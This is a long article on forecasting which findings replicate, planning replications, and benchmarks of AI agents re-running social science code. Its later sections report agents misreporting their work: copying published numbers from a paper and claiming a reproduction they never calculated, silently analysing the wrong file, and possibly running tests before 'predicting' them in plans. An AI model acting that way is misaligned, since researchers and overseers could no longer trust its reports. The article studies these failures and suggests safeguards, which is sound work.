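The Center for Open Science reported success rates of 76% for Replication Markets and 78% for repliCATS by the best-performing metric. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%), with a median AUC of 0.76 for both. These results come from only 37 replications, so the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. People can forecast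 replication better than chance, but SCORE's results don't show which method is better.

The three automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. The teams had designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements, partly because they had many of these and few replication outcomes. A system built that way can learn which claims experts find plausible without learning much about which claims are true.

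### Markets run by bots

SCORE's synthetic prediction market, a betting market whose traders are bots, was developed at Pennsylvania State University. The bots are simple programs, not language models. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe a version in which software extracts 41 features from each paper, covering its statistics, authors, journal and funding. Each bot represents one study that others have already tried to replicate. It buys only "will replicate" contracts if that study replicated, and only "will not replicate" contracts if it failed. The bot buys when the new paper's features are close enough to those of its study, and how close they must be depends on the price.

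A formula called a logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price after each trade. In its usual form, the price of a "will replicate" contract is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/b)), where d is the number of "will replicate" contracts sold minus the number of "will not replicate" contracts sold, and a larger b makes the price move more slowly. If b is 100 and d is 50, the price is 62 cents. The final price is the forecast. During training, bots that make money are copied with small mutations, and the others are removed.

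Chakravorti and colleagues tested whether adding people to markets of bots improves predictions. They trained the bots on 402 replication outcomes. In April 2023 they ran markets with 97 researchers on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were still unpublished. Mixed markets of people and bots had a lower average error than bots alone in economics, sociology and political science. Their error was nearly identical in psychology and higher in marketing and education. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives.

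The evidence is weaker than that. Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, point out that the bots on their own predicted success for all 30 claims, and that five claims per field are too few to rank anything. Seventeen claims replicated, so the bots were right on 17, while the published prices show that the hybrid markets were right on 16. The Brier score calculated from those prices is 0.249 for the bots and 0.246 for the hybrid markets. Giving every claim a 57% chance of replicating, the overall rate, would also have scored 0.246. In the three fields where people also traded without bots, they were right on 9 of 15 claims, compared with 8 for the bots and 7 for the hybrid markets.

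### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened the problem to anyone with an automated method. For each claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. One claim held that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = .006). Teams could train on several hundred past replications and submit up to three sets of scores per round. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) covers the first round, and the Center for Open Science later compared all three, using each team's best set:

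| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with known outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Uncertainty part of the Brier score | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, claims replicated about half the time whatever score they received. All ten teams did better than random scores, but none did better than giving every claim a score of 0.5.

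Before round 2, the Center for Open Science gave teams the outcomes from round 1. In round 2, about 33% of the claims in the bottom-rated fifth replicated, compared with 78% of those in the top-rated fifth. Median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 0.51 to 0.63, according to the Center's preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Calibration also improved, although the Center notes that most scores for successful and failed claims still overlapped. The median AUC was still below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters, though the two groups assessed different claims.

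The Brier score worsened in round 3, but the ranking held up fairly well. Of the claims in the top-rated fifth, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom-rated fifth. The Center thinks that worse calibration explains more of the decline than the modest drop in resolution. High scores were much too high, possibly because teams had learned from two rounds in which more than half of the claims replicated. The outcomes also came from a project on health behaviour, while those in rounds 1 and 2 came from SCORE. A forecaster trained on one body of research may need recalibrating before anyone uses it on another.

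With only 41 claims, luck could easily move a team's Brier score by 0.02 or more, so the split between the 8 teams below 0.25 and the 7 at or above it is rough. Picking each team's best set after seeing the outcomes also makes the results of every round look slightly better than they should.

The Center has said that automated forecasts must consistently score below 0.20 to be a viable answer to the shortage of reviewers. It also promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems, but this does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

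### What a forecast adds to a hundred checks

A team with 500 claims like those in round 2 and a budget for 100 replications would find 45 failures on average if it chose claims at random, and about 67 if it chose those with the lowest forecast scores. It would need about 149 random replications to find 67 failures. At round 3's rates, choosing by score would find about 71 failures instead of 54. In round 1, choosing by score would have found almost no additional failures.

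However, about 225 of the 500 claims are false leads by this standard, so about 158 remain among the 400 that nobody checked. The team has also spent a third of its budget on claims that held up. That spending is worthwhile if the claims matter, since a successful replication is useful evidence too.

Checking the claims most likely to fail will find the most failures, but it may not teach us the most. If a reliable forecaster gives a claim a 3% chance of replicating, a replication will probably only confirm what people already suspected. It is worth running mainly when others still rely on the claim. Reliable forecasts this extreme do not exist yet, so the conflict between finding failures and learning is small for now.

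Importance should usually count for more than the forecast. In round 2, the bottom-rated fifth of claims failed about three times as often as the top-rated fifth (67% against 22%). In Isager and colleagues' comparison sample, a paper at the 75th percentile received five times as many citations per year as one at the 25th. If a team ranks claims by multiplying citations per year by the chance of failure, the ranking will depend mostly on citations, and how the team measures importance will matter more than a moderate improvement in the forecasts.

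All of these forecasts were built to predict whether a finding will replicate on new data, not whether a paper's code runs or reproduces the published numbers. Replicability and reproducibility are only weakly related. Where a replication package exists, re-running it may take so little effort that ranking the claims first hardly matters.

### How scores can mislead

The most immediate danger is that people will treat a score as a final judgment on a claim. In round 2, anyone who dismissed the bottom-rated fifth of claims would have been wrong about a third of them, and anyone who trusted the top-rated fifth would have been wrong about 22%. Lee argues that people often make this kind of mistake, which Lee calls *inference by false ascent*. They redescribe a narrow measure as something grander, then apply it to purposes it does not suit. For example, librarians first used the journal impact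 factor to choose which journals to buy, and others later used it to judge individual papers and researchers.

Lee's main example is the 2020 text model by Yang and colleagues, who counted a replication as successful if the replication team judged it so. By that standard, 39% of the studies in the 2015 psychology project replicated. When the original and new data are pooled, 68% have a significant combined result. A model trained on the stricter label will therefore give low scores to many claims that the pooled evidence supports. That may be fine for deciding what to replicate, but Yang and colleagues also presented the model as a way to improve confidence in findings, which Lee considers a different purpose.

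Forecasts can also be unfair to particular fields or authors. Psychology and economics supplied 351 of the 402 outcomes that Chakravorti and colleagues used for training, while political science supplied 6 and education 5. Their model's features include characteristics of the authors and the journal, so it could learn to score unknown researchers lower regardless of their evidence. Rajtmajer and colleagues warn of bias in automated assessment generally. Kellogg Insight reports that adding the authors' gender and the prestige of their institutions to the 2020 model did not change its predictions. But this does not rule out bias from the wording itself, for instance against people writing in a second language.

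Selective checking could then make a bias worse. If teams replicate only low-scoring claims, most of the failures they record will be in fields the model already scores low, and a new model trained on those records may score those fields even lower. One safeguard is to pick some claims at random. If the team aimed 80 of the 100 replications at the lowest scores and drew the other 20 at random from the whole queue, it would find about 63 failures instead of 67, and the random 20 would show over time whether the scores still predict failure.

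Authors may also learn to write papers that score well. Uzzi proposed that researchers run their drafts through the model and retrace their steps if the score is poor. But an author could instead have a language model reword the paper until the score improves, and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos's finding about language style suggests that this might work. Rewording is less likely to change forecasts based on p-values, but those forecasts give authors a reason to try different analyses until they get a smaller p-value. Vu and Faridani raise a similar worry about stricter significance thresholds. A score used only to order a private queue of claims to check gives authors little reason to do either, which is a good argument for keeping scores out of hiring, funding and publication decisions.

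## Writing the replication plan

After choosing a paper, a team picks one claim and designs a test that the claim could pass or fail. The team decides what data it needs and how many observations, and it fixes the analysis and the success criterion before anyone sees a result. Several of these decisions require judgement, and a bad one can make a true claim fail or a false one pass.

### Pinning down the claim

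A paper usually makes many claims. In the papers where SCORE's coders recorded every claim, they found about 15 per paper, but SCORE tested only one claim from most papers. The Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019), a call for collaborators, described a plan to code each sampled paper for its primary claim, the key features of its design and its key statistics. The Center later reported extracting 7,066 claims by hand.

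In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues use the example of a 2009 US study of political behaviour that showed participants President Obama. Suppose, for illustration, that 206 American adults saw a photograph of Obama, and that those who trusted him more also trusted the federal government more, with r = 0.25. (These are the median sample size and median effect size among the original studies in SCORE.) The abstract might say that trust in leaders spills over into trust in institutions, but this is too broad to test because it could also cover bishops and churches. The replication team therefore needs a narrower focal claim, that American adults who trust the president more also trust the federal government more. They link this claim to the one correlation that supports it, and record who took part, what they saw, how the study measured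 both kinds of trust and which other variables it controlled for.

If a paper reports several results for the same claim, the team has to choose one as central or decide in advance how to combine them. Requiring every result to replicate makes the test harder to pass. If two effects are independent and the team has a 90% chance of detecting each, it has an 81% chance of detecting both.

### Deciding what to keep

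If the original study showed people Obama, Tyner and colleagues say a replication today could show Obama again, the current US president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. They say the choice depends on which features of the stimulus are essential to the claim.

The claim here concerns a sitting president and the government he runs. Showing participants Obama in 2026 would copy the original materials exactly but probably test a different claim, because he no longer runs the government they are rating. Donald Trump is the better choice for American participants, and the prime minister for Canadian ones. If the original authors had attributed the effect to something particular to Obama, such as his being the first Black president, the team would have to keep him. A team with enough money could show Obama to a second group, as long as it says in advance which group provides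 the main test.

Tyner and colleagues describe calling a study a replication as a theoretical commitment to the view that both studies test the same claim. That view can be wrong, and people usually start arguing about it after a replication fails. A plan should therefore give the reason for each change to the original method before anyone knows the result. SCORE told its teams to aim for "a good faith test of the original claim" and allowed changes to the method that made the test better.

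The same problem comes up with less famous stimuli. FORRT's guide to replication describes a study from 2000 that asked Germans to value a ten-year-old 1987 Opel Kadett in Deutschmarks. A replication has to change both the car and the currency, and the original paper doesn't say what conditions a new car should meet. Other papers leave out materials, use software that no longer runs or need participants who are hard to find online. FORRT also recommends adding checks that help interpret a null result. In the Obama example, the team could ask participants who the person in the photograph is and what office he holds.

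Asking the original authors for advice is sensible when a paper leaves out details, and SCORE invited them to review its plans. It is less clear whether their advice changes the results. Many Labs 5, a project that FORRT cites, repeated ten replications using protocols revised after the original authors had commented, and got almost the same effect sizes. In studies of social priming (subtle cues that supposedly alter behaviour), however, having an original author on the team was the strongest predictor of a successful replication. This may be because original authors know how to run the study properly, or because they bring the same biases to it again.

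### Finding or specifying new data

Teams collected new data for 98 of SCORE's 164 replicated papers and used existing data that the original study had not used for the other 66. The options depend on the claim. Testing the effect of a photograph requires new participants, but researchers could test the correlation in the example with an existing survey that has questions about trust in the president and in the government.

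An existing data set used for a replication has to measure the same things as the original study, in a population to which the claim should apply. To test a finding that Paraguayan women exposed to partner violence had worse mental health, one SCORE team used similar data from Nicaragua. The data also have to be independent of the original data. SCORE left 27 replications out of its main results because the teams had mixed new observations with the original ones, which pulls the new estimate towards the old one.

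Searching for such data takes enough work that SCORE sometimes made it a separate job. A "data finder" located and prepared the data, and another team ran the analysis.

### How many people

Suppose the team wants 90% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual method for a correlation first converts r to a quantity called Fisher's z:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

Estimates of z scatter around the true value with a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of people. A significant result needs an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 90% of estimates to clear that line, the true z has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it, which makes 3.24 in all. Rearranging gives:

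n = (3.24 ÷ z)² + 3

For r = 0.25, z is 0.255 and the team needs about 164 people. The table shows how that number changes when the team plans for a smaller effect.

| Planning value | r | People needed | Power if the true r is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published effect | 0.25 | 164 | 25% |
| Safeguard value (explained below) | 0.194 | 276 | 38% |
| 75% of the published effect | 0.188 | 295 | 40% |
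| Half the published effect | 0.125 | 668 | 73% |
| Median effect in SCORE's replications | 0.10 | 1,047 | 90% |

The published effect is a poor basis for choosing a sample size, even though it is the only estimate most teams have. It is imprecise because, with 206 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.25 runs from about 0.12 to 0.37. It is also probably too high, like most published effects. If the true correlation is 0.10, a team that recruits 164 people will fail to detect it three times out of four, and may then report that a real effect failed to replicate.

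*Safeguard power*, which Marco Perugini and colleagues proposed in 2014, accounts for the imprecision of the published effect. The team plans for the lower end of a confidence interval around that effect, usually a 60% interval, so that there is only about a 20% chance that the true effect is smaller. Weaker original evidence therefore requires a larger replication. If the original study found r = 0.25 with 206 people, the lower end is 0.194 and the replication needs 276 people. With only 62 people in the original study, r = 0.25 is barely significant, the lower end is 0.145 and the replication needs 497. The method does not correct for selection, and the 0.194 in the first example is still nearly twice the median effect in SCORE's replications.

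The alternative is to ignore the published estimate and plan for the *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest effect that would still matter to anyone who uses the claim. If the team sets this at r = 0.10, it needs 1,047 people to detect it. The team can also run a one-sided test of whether the effect is smaller than that. If the true effect is zero, 854 people give a 90% chance of ruling out r = 0.10. A failed replication can then show that the effect is too small to matter, at least to readers who accept the threshold. The threshold is hard to choose, because a correlation of 0.10 may be trivial for a theory of political trust and important for a cheap drug.

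When nobody can agree on a threshold, a team can derive one from the original study's sample size. Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" method tests whether the effect is smaller than one that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For an original study of 206 people, that is about r = 0.11. Simonsohn recommends recruiting 2.5 times the original sample, or 515 people here, which gives 80% power if the true effect is zero. FORRT considers 80% power too low for a replication and recommends 4.5 times the original sample (927 people) for 95% power. Ruling out every effect in the original confidence interval can take far more people. In FORRT's example, three studies found an average r of −0.11 with an interval from −0.22 to −0.01, and ruling out an effect of −0.01 would take 108,218 people.

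In the Obama example, a team that can recruit about 1,000 people should do so. A team that can recruit only 300 can still run the study, but its plan should state that a null result would be evidence against an effect near 0.25 and only weak evidence against one near 0.10.

A team replicating a claim with existing data can't recruit more people, so it calculates the smallest effect the sample can reliably detect. A survey of 500 people, for example, has 90% power to detect a correlation of about 0.14 or more, and the team has to decide whether that is sensitive enough. In SCORE, the median power to detect an effect 75% as large as the original was 94.5% for replications with new data and 83.7% for those with existing data.

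Small pilot studies don't help in choosing the planning value, since their estimates are even less precise than the published one. Simulated participants are a worse source for this value. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes research in which a language model's answers varied much less than people's. When the researchers put those answers into a standard power formula, the resulting sample size was far too small. An agent asked to plan a study can easily generate such answers, so its instructions should forbid using them to choose the planning value.

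### Fixing the analysis and registering the plan

Replicators have as much room to choose a convenient analysis as original authors do. FORRT advises them to follow the original analysis closely, including its rules for excluding participants and transforming variables. If better methods now exist, replicators can run both versions, but the plan should name one as the main test. FORRT warns that a preregistration without an analysis plan does not protect against p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

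When the original method is flawed, repeating it can reproduce the result without supporting the claim. The Dunning–Kruger effect, for example, is the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. Much of the original pattern may come from regression to the mean, which would produce something similar from random noise. The plan therefore has to include a sounder test and state that the verdict on the claim depends on that test.

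Next, the team has to choose a success criterion before it sees the data, because different criteria can give different verdicts on the same data. It can also set conditions to be checked in order. In the Obama example, it might first require that at least 90% of participants recognise the president, and treat the study as uninformative if fewer do.

In SCORE, an independent editor managed the review of each plan, and the team preregistered the plan only after it was approved. The Center for Open Science keeps hundreds of SCORE registrations in a searchable public registry. Teams may still depart from a plan, but they should list every change and show how it affected the result. FORRT also suggests writing the analysis code in advance and trying it on simulated data. Using made-up data is harmless here because the trial only tests whether the code runs and recovers an effect that the team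 built into the data.

A plan needs more detail when a language model is part of the study, for example to sort participants' written answers into categories. Trying another prompt or model takes almost no time or money, so a researcher can keep going until the result looks right. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends registering the prompts, the settings, the rules for reading and rejecting the model's output, and how to choose the model for the final test. That model can be one that hasn't been released yet. The researcher names the eligible model families and sets thresholds such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score.

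### ReplicatorBench

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can do this planning and the work that follows it. It uses 39 SCORE replications for which a single statistical test decided the outcome and the human team's plan, data and code were available. The claim met the human team's criteria in 20 of them, so an agent that always reported success would be right only about half the time.

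The agent receives the paper and the focal claim, then works through the stages below. Nguyen and colleagues graded 3,128 items, which they call checkpoints.

| Stage | What the agent produces | Checkpoints | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A record of the original study with 24 entries | 936 | Records made by trained annotators |
| Data search | Links to new data (19 studies only) | 86 | Links in the human team's preregistration |
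| Design | A preregistration with 30 entries | 1,170 | The human team's preregistration |
| Execution | Working code and its output | 390 | A checklist of ten items per study |
| Interpretation | 13 findings about the result | 507 | The human team's final report |
| Verdict | Criteria met or unmet | 39 | The human team's verdict |

Nguyen and colleagues built one scaffold, ReplicatorAgent, and ran it with four OpenAI models. In the main test, they gave the agents the human team's new data and code, and had them translate any code in other languages into Python. The scores run from 0 to 100:

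| Model | Extraction | Studies with all data sources found | Design | Execution | Interpretation | Verdict agrees with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64 | 3 of 19 | 79 | 95 | 91 | 77% |
| o3 | 61 | 3 of 19 | 84 | 95 | 95 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 2 of 19 | 77 | 80 | 82 | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 3 of 19 | 69 | 69 | 87 | 49% |

Nguyen and colleagues scored human annotators on extraction by comparing each one's record with those of the other two, and the annotators scored 71. The models scored 7 to 14 points lower. A perfect score is not a realistic target, because trained people given the same paper and claim do not fully agree on what the study did.

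The agents did poorly at finding new data. No model found every source that the human team had used in more than 3 of the 19 studies (16%), though GPT-5 found at least one source in 12 of them. Only about one in 14 of the links that GPT-5 returned was correct, and models tuned for search did no better. The grading accepted any link to the right website, such as the US Census Bureau's, but gave no credit for a different data set that was equally suitable. The agents may therefore have found some useful data despite their low scores.

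This failure did not affect the later scores, because every agent received the right data before the design stage. GPT-5's 77% is therefore how often it agreed with the human verdict (30 of 39 studies) after someone else had found the data and written the code. With so few studies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. Agents and people analysed the same data, so a perfect agent should have agreed nearly every time.

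Nguyen and colleagues then withheld the code from GPT-5, so that it had to write its own from the description of the method. Its design score rose because it spent more time exploring the data and wrote a more detailed data plan. But its interpretation score fell, and its verdict matched the human one less often.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared running the code in its original language with translating it into Python. Translation raised the execution score for all three models they tested (from 78 to 94 for GPT-5), mainly by avoiding installation problems. Agreement with the human verdict also improved, although they warn that translation can introduce errors.

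### Errors that stop a run and errors that do not

A script sorted the errors in the logs of the 19 observational studies. GPT-4o had 193 errors, most of them from failing to load the data or handle its format. GPT-5 had 38 and o3 had 35. GPT-5-mini rarely had trouble with the data but made 74 errors in writing the analysis. The script relied on keywords in error messages, so these counts are approximate and leave out errors that produced no message.

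The more dangerous kind of mistake produces no error message. In one run, an agent translating an analysis of trust in parliament from R into Python forgot to load the data. When the program crashed, the agent added a line to load a file called "data_clean", but the original code used "data_clean_5pct". Both files were in the folder, so the program ran without errors on the wrong data and led to the wrong conclusion. Checking the run against a plan that names the exact file and the expected number of rows would catch this mistake.

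### How far to trust the grades

Nguyen and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, for every stage except the data search and the verdict. Their main judge was GPT-4o. On extraction, its scores correlated strongly with those of human graders (rank correlation 0.86). On a sample of 128 checkpoints from the later stages, the correlation was 0.66, and the human graders agreed only moderately with one another.

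When GPT-5 was the judge instead of GPT-4o, the design scores fell from between 69 and 84 to between 43 and 54, and GPT-4o's interpretation score fell from 82 to 53. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.40. GPT-4o agreed with people better than GPT-5 did, so Nguyen and colleagues kept it as the judge, but the gap is too wide to read a design score of 79 as "79% right". The verdict scores are safer, because they compare one yes-or-no answer with another.

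### Agents' plans and human plans

A SCORE team's reviewed preregistration set out how the team would build the data set, which models it would fit and what would count as success. The agents filled in a form with seven headings: hypothesis, study type, data plan, method, codebase, software environment and analysis steps. The codebase and software environment headings are about getting a program to run, which human plans usually need to say less about.

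The form has no heading for sample size, which the agent does not need to plan because the data already exist. The benchmark also sets the same success criterion for everyone. ReplicatorBench therefore tests little of the judgement that goes into a plan, such as choosing a leader to replace Obama or deciding how small an effect is worth detecting. The design score measures how closely a plan resembles the human one, so an agent would lose marks for a different but defensible choice and gain them for copying a poor choice from the human team's code.

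GPT-5's plans were less detailed than o3's. They often listed only the steps for translating the code and left inspecting the data until execution. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a different division of work, not a real failure. Their view is fair for running code, but leaving the data until later is a weakness for preregistration, because someone who first looks closely at the data after registering the plan will make some decisions with the data already in view.

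The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) emphasises that agents must preregister before running the analysis. This order alone gives little protection, because an agent that can open the data while writing the plan could run the main test first and then "predict" the answer. A team can prevent this by giving the agent only the paper and a description of the variables, registering the plan with a date, and then releasing the data. The team should also keep the agent's logs, since an agent can write twenty plans in an afternoon and a registry shows only the one that someone chose to submit.

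### Newer models

None of the four models is newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so these results understate what agents can do now. The center announced in June 2026 that Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) had accepted ReplicatorBench, which should have produced new scores. But in mid-November, the HAL page still listed nine benchmarks without ReplicatorBench and said that updates with new models were paused. No run of ReplicatorBench with a 2026 model appears to have been published by early December.

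Results on related tasks suggest that at least the execution scores are out of date. Princeton's team has declared a benchmark for re-running authors' code solved. Kohler and colleagues tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on rebuilding analyses without the original code. For the three best agents, the rebuilt estimates had the same sign as the published ones more than 85% of the time. Both tasks give the agent the data, so neither shows whether newer models are better at finding new data, the weakest part of the 2025 results.

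## Re-running the authors' code

When the authors have deposited a replication package, the next step is to run their code on their data. This needs less judgement than any other part of a check, and agents have become good at it. It can still be slow, because most authors write code for their own computer and never try it on another.

### From package to matched numbers

1. *Fetch the package.* Most packages sit in public repositories such as the Harvard Dataverse or GitHub. Xu and Yang's software at first downloaded some unrelated data sets with similar titles. When they made it look for a link in the paper before searching, its success rate on a set of political science papers rose from 62.9% to 88.6%.
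2. *Rebuild the environment.* The environment is the software that the code needs, including the programming language and its add-on libraries, all in versions that work together. Authors often leave some of this out of their instructions, and some of it disappears. R's official archive retired three widely used mapping libraries in 2023, for example.
3. *Repair the paths.* A script may look for its data in a folder that exists only on the author's laptop.
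4. *Run the scripts in order.* Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, describe a package in which one script creates a data file that another script needs. Running them in the wrong order causes a crash or a wrong result. Other scripts only display a figure on the screen, so the agent has to add a line that saves it.
5. *Match each output to a number in the paper.* Xu and Yang round the code's result to as many decimal places as the paper gives, then require the two to be equal. An output of −0.7092 therefore matches a published −0.709. The match also has to come from the right regression, because a package that prints hundreds of coefficients will contain some that equal a published −0.02 by accident.

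### Which repairs are legitimate

In a trial of people working with agents, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, told the agents: "Do not modify any script's scientific logic." The agents could change only what the code needed in order to run, such as library versions, paths and outdated functions. Most repairs are easy to sort by this rule, but some need a closer look:

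| Repair | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|
| Install a missing library, correct a path, create an output folder, save a figure | None |
| Replace a function that newer software has dropped, correct a column name, skip a script that crashes | Usually none, but someone should check |
| Use much newer libraries, or translate the code into another language | Can shift the numbers |
| Change the sample, the control variables or the random seed to get closer to the published figure | Changes the analysis |

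Nadgir and colleagues found one task whose answer depended on whether the code ran in Python 3.6, which the original authors had used, or in Python 3.12 with newer libraries. In another task, the script set a random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws) in its first lines, so an agent that ran only the part it needed skipped the seed and got different draws.

Translating code into another language can have a similar effect. Xu and Yang's software re-estimates some Stata results in R as a cross-check (Stata is a commercial statistics program that many social scientists use). For one published coefficient of −2.965, the original code gave −2.965 and the R version gave −2.989. The software counted this as an excellent match, which is reasonable for a cross-check, but it is not an exact reproduction.

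Corrections to variable names also need care. One script that Xu and Yang repaired used a column name that did not match the data, and after the correction the script reproduced the published main table. But at a later stage, their software accepts a variable name that differs from the one in the code by up to two characters. That rule could accept "income_2" in place of a missing "income_1".

Fixing the original code also works better than rewriting it. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of an error and fixed it, against 67.8% when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. Agents rewrite code when they are already stuck, which probably explains part of the gap, but the gap was about as wide on the 26 packages where agents had tried both.

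### What the log should contain

A reader who doubts a result should be able to see every change the agent made. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, had their agents log the commands they ran, the errors they met, the fixes they applied and whether the run succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' agents edit copies of the scripts, so anyone can compare them with the originals line by line. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a setup that also records the model, the prompt, every tool call and the cost.

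The log should also name the scaffold's version. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex than with a later one. Dividing the run into stages with separate records also helps. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes an agent that keeps separate records for planning, preparing the environment, running the code and extracting the results.

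An agent's stated confidence cannot replace a log. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how sure they were of each answer. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### Xu and Yang's workflow

The largest of these efforts is Xu and Yang's, which measured reproducibility in political science. It covered 384 papers, eight per journal per year, containing 3,382 regression models. The software ran 2,012 scripts without human help.

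The system has three layers. At the top, Claude chooses the next step and interprets error messages, but it never calculates an estimate. The middle layer contains written instructions for each step and a record of past failures and their fixes. At the bottom, ordinary programs handle the files and do all the statistics, so the same version of the system always gives the same numbers for the same package. When Claude encounters a new kind of failure, it proposes a fix, which a person reviews before it becomes a permanent rule.

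After the code runs, a model that can read images extracts the coefficients from the paper's tables, and a program compares them with the output. If more than 80% match, the paper counts as at least largely reproducible. Otherwise, the software attempts up to three more repairs before giving a verdict.

Xu and Yang demonstrate this on Miguel Rueda's 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia. The software ran 25 Stata scripts and matched 31 of the 35 coefficients. The other four depend on survey data that the author was not allowed to share. The process, including some extra statistical tests, took less than four minutes. Across the sample, the median time for papers that reached this stage was under ten minutes, and the slowest took about an hour.

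This workflow produced the 94.4% success rate for papers with usable data and code. Of the other 14 papers, seven had packages that lacked some of the data or code, or contained a file that nobody could open. For six, the software could not finish the run or match the outputs to the right tables. For only one paper, the code ran and clearly gave different numbers from those published. So in these journals, re-running code mostly turns up missing files and rarely wrong numbers, at least among regression coefficients.

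A first attempt on packages from another field would probably do worse than 94.4%, because Xu and Yang kept adding rules as they met new problems. About 40% of the problem types they list first appeared during evaluation, and the success rate on the papers they used for development rose from about 63% to 92.5%.

### SocSci-Repro-Bench

If an agent fails to reproduce a paper's results, the cause may be the agent or the replication package. Alizadeh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench to isolate failures caused by the agent. They took 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, mostly from general science journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. They ran each package by hand three times and kept only the results that matched the paper every time. For example, they dropped a result from a study of misinformation on Facebook because it came out as 2.32,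 2.34 and 2.38 in the three runs.

They wrote 221 tasks from the remaining results. Most require finding a single number, such as a coefficient, or reading something from a plot, such as which measure has the largest effect. Ten are impossible because the package lacks the data, so the right answer is "No Data". For example, the package for a study of people who cheat on surveys includes the German sample but not the American one.

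The agents worked without web access and without the paper. Research assistants had removed titles, author names and saved results from the packages. Each agent did the whole benchmark three times, with these average results:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks right | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task right | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks with no answer because the code would not run | 0% | 17.8% |
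| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 100% |

The paper scores are lower than the task scores because one mistake fails the whole paper. With about four tasks per paper, an agent that gets 93.4% of tasks right would get about 76% of papers entirely right if its mistakes were scattered at random. Claude Code's paper score was close to this.

These scores measure how often an agent raises a false alarm, not how much of social science is reproducible, because Alizadeh and colleagues had already established that the tasks could be done. Claude Code got at least one answer wrong in 22% of papers, although nearly all the tasks came from code that worked. A journal that blamed authors for every mismatch would do so wrongly for about one paper in five.

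### Why runs failed

Most of the failures that Alizadeh and colleagues list for Codex came from the computing environment. Some scripts needed Stata, which was not installed. Others pointed to a folder on the author's own drive, called a Python function that newer versions have removed, or worked only inside RStudio, a program many people use to write R code. One script did not load a library it needed, probably because its author always had it loaded already.

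This is partly due to how they built the benchmark. A person had already run all the code successfully, so the main remaining risk was the move to a new computer. But such a move can also break real packages. Four of the ten packages that Xu and Yang's software repaired lacked an add-on command for Stata.

The gap between the two agents is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. With the same instructions as Claude Code, Codex got only 47.2% of tasks right, so Alizadeh and colleagues gave it more guidance, telling it to write a fresh script for each paper and convert Stata code into R. Nadgir and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting code is the riskier method. In their tests, the same model in Codex got 97.4% of tasks right on a different benchmark, where the agents could use the web and the packages came from a repository that checks that code runs, so they were tidier than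 packages in ordinary archives.

### When the agent can see the published results

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with the paper's PDF added to each package. In a third version, the prompt also told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and to choose the results closest to the published ones.

| | Code and data only | With the PDF | With the PDF and the prompt |
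|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: all tasks right | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code: impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex: all tasks right | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex: impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The PDF made both agents slightly more accurate overall. It helped Codex most with running the code, and the share of papers for which Codex produced no answer fell from 27.0% to 5.6%. But both agents became worse at noticing that a task could not be done. They took the number from the paper instead of saying that the data were missing, which leads an agent to report a successful reproduction of a result it never calculated.

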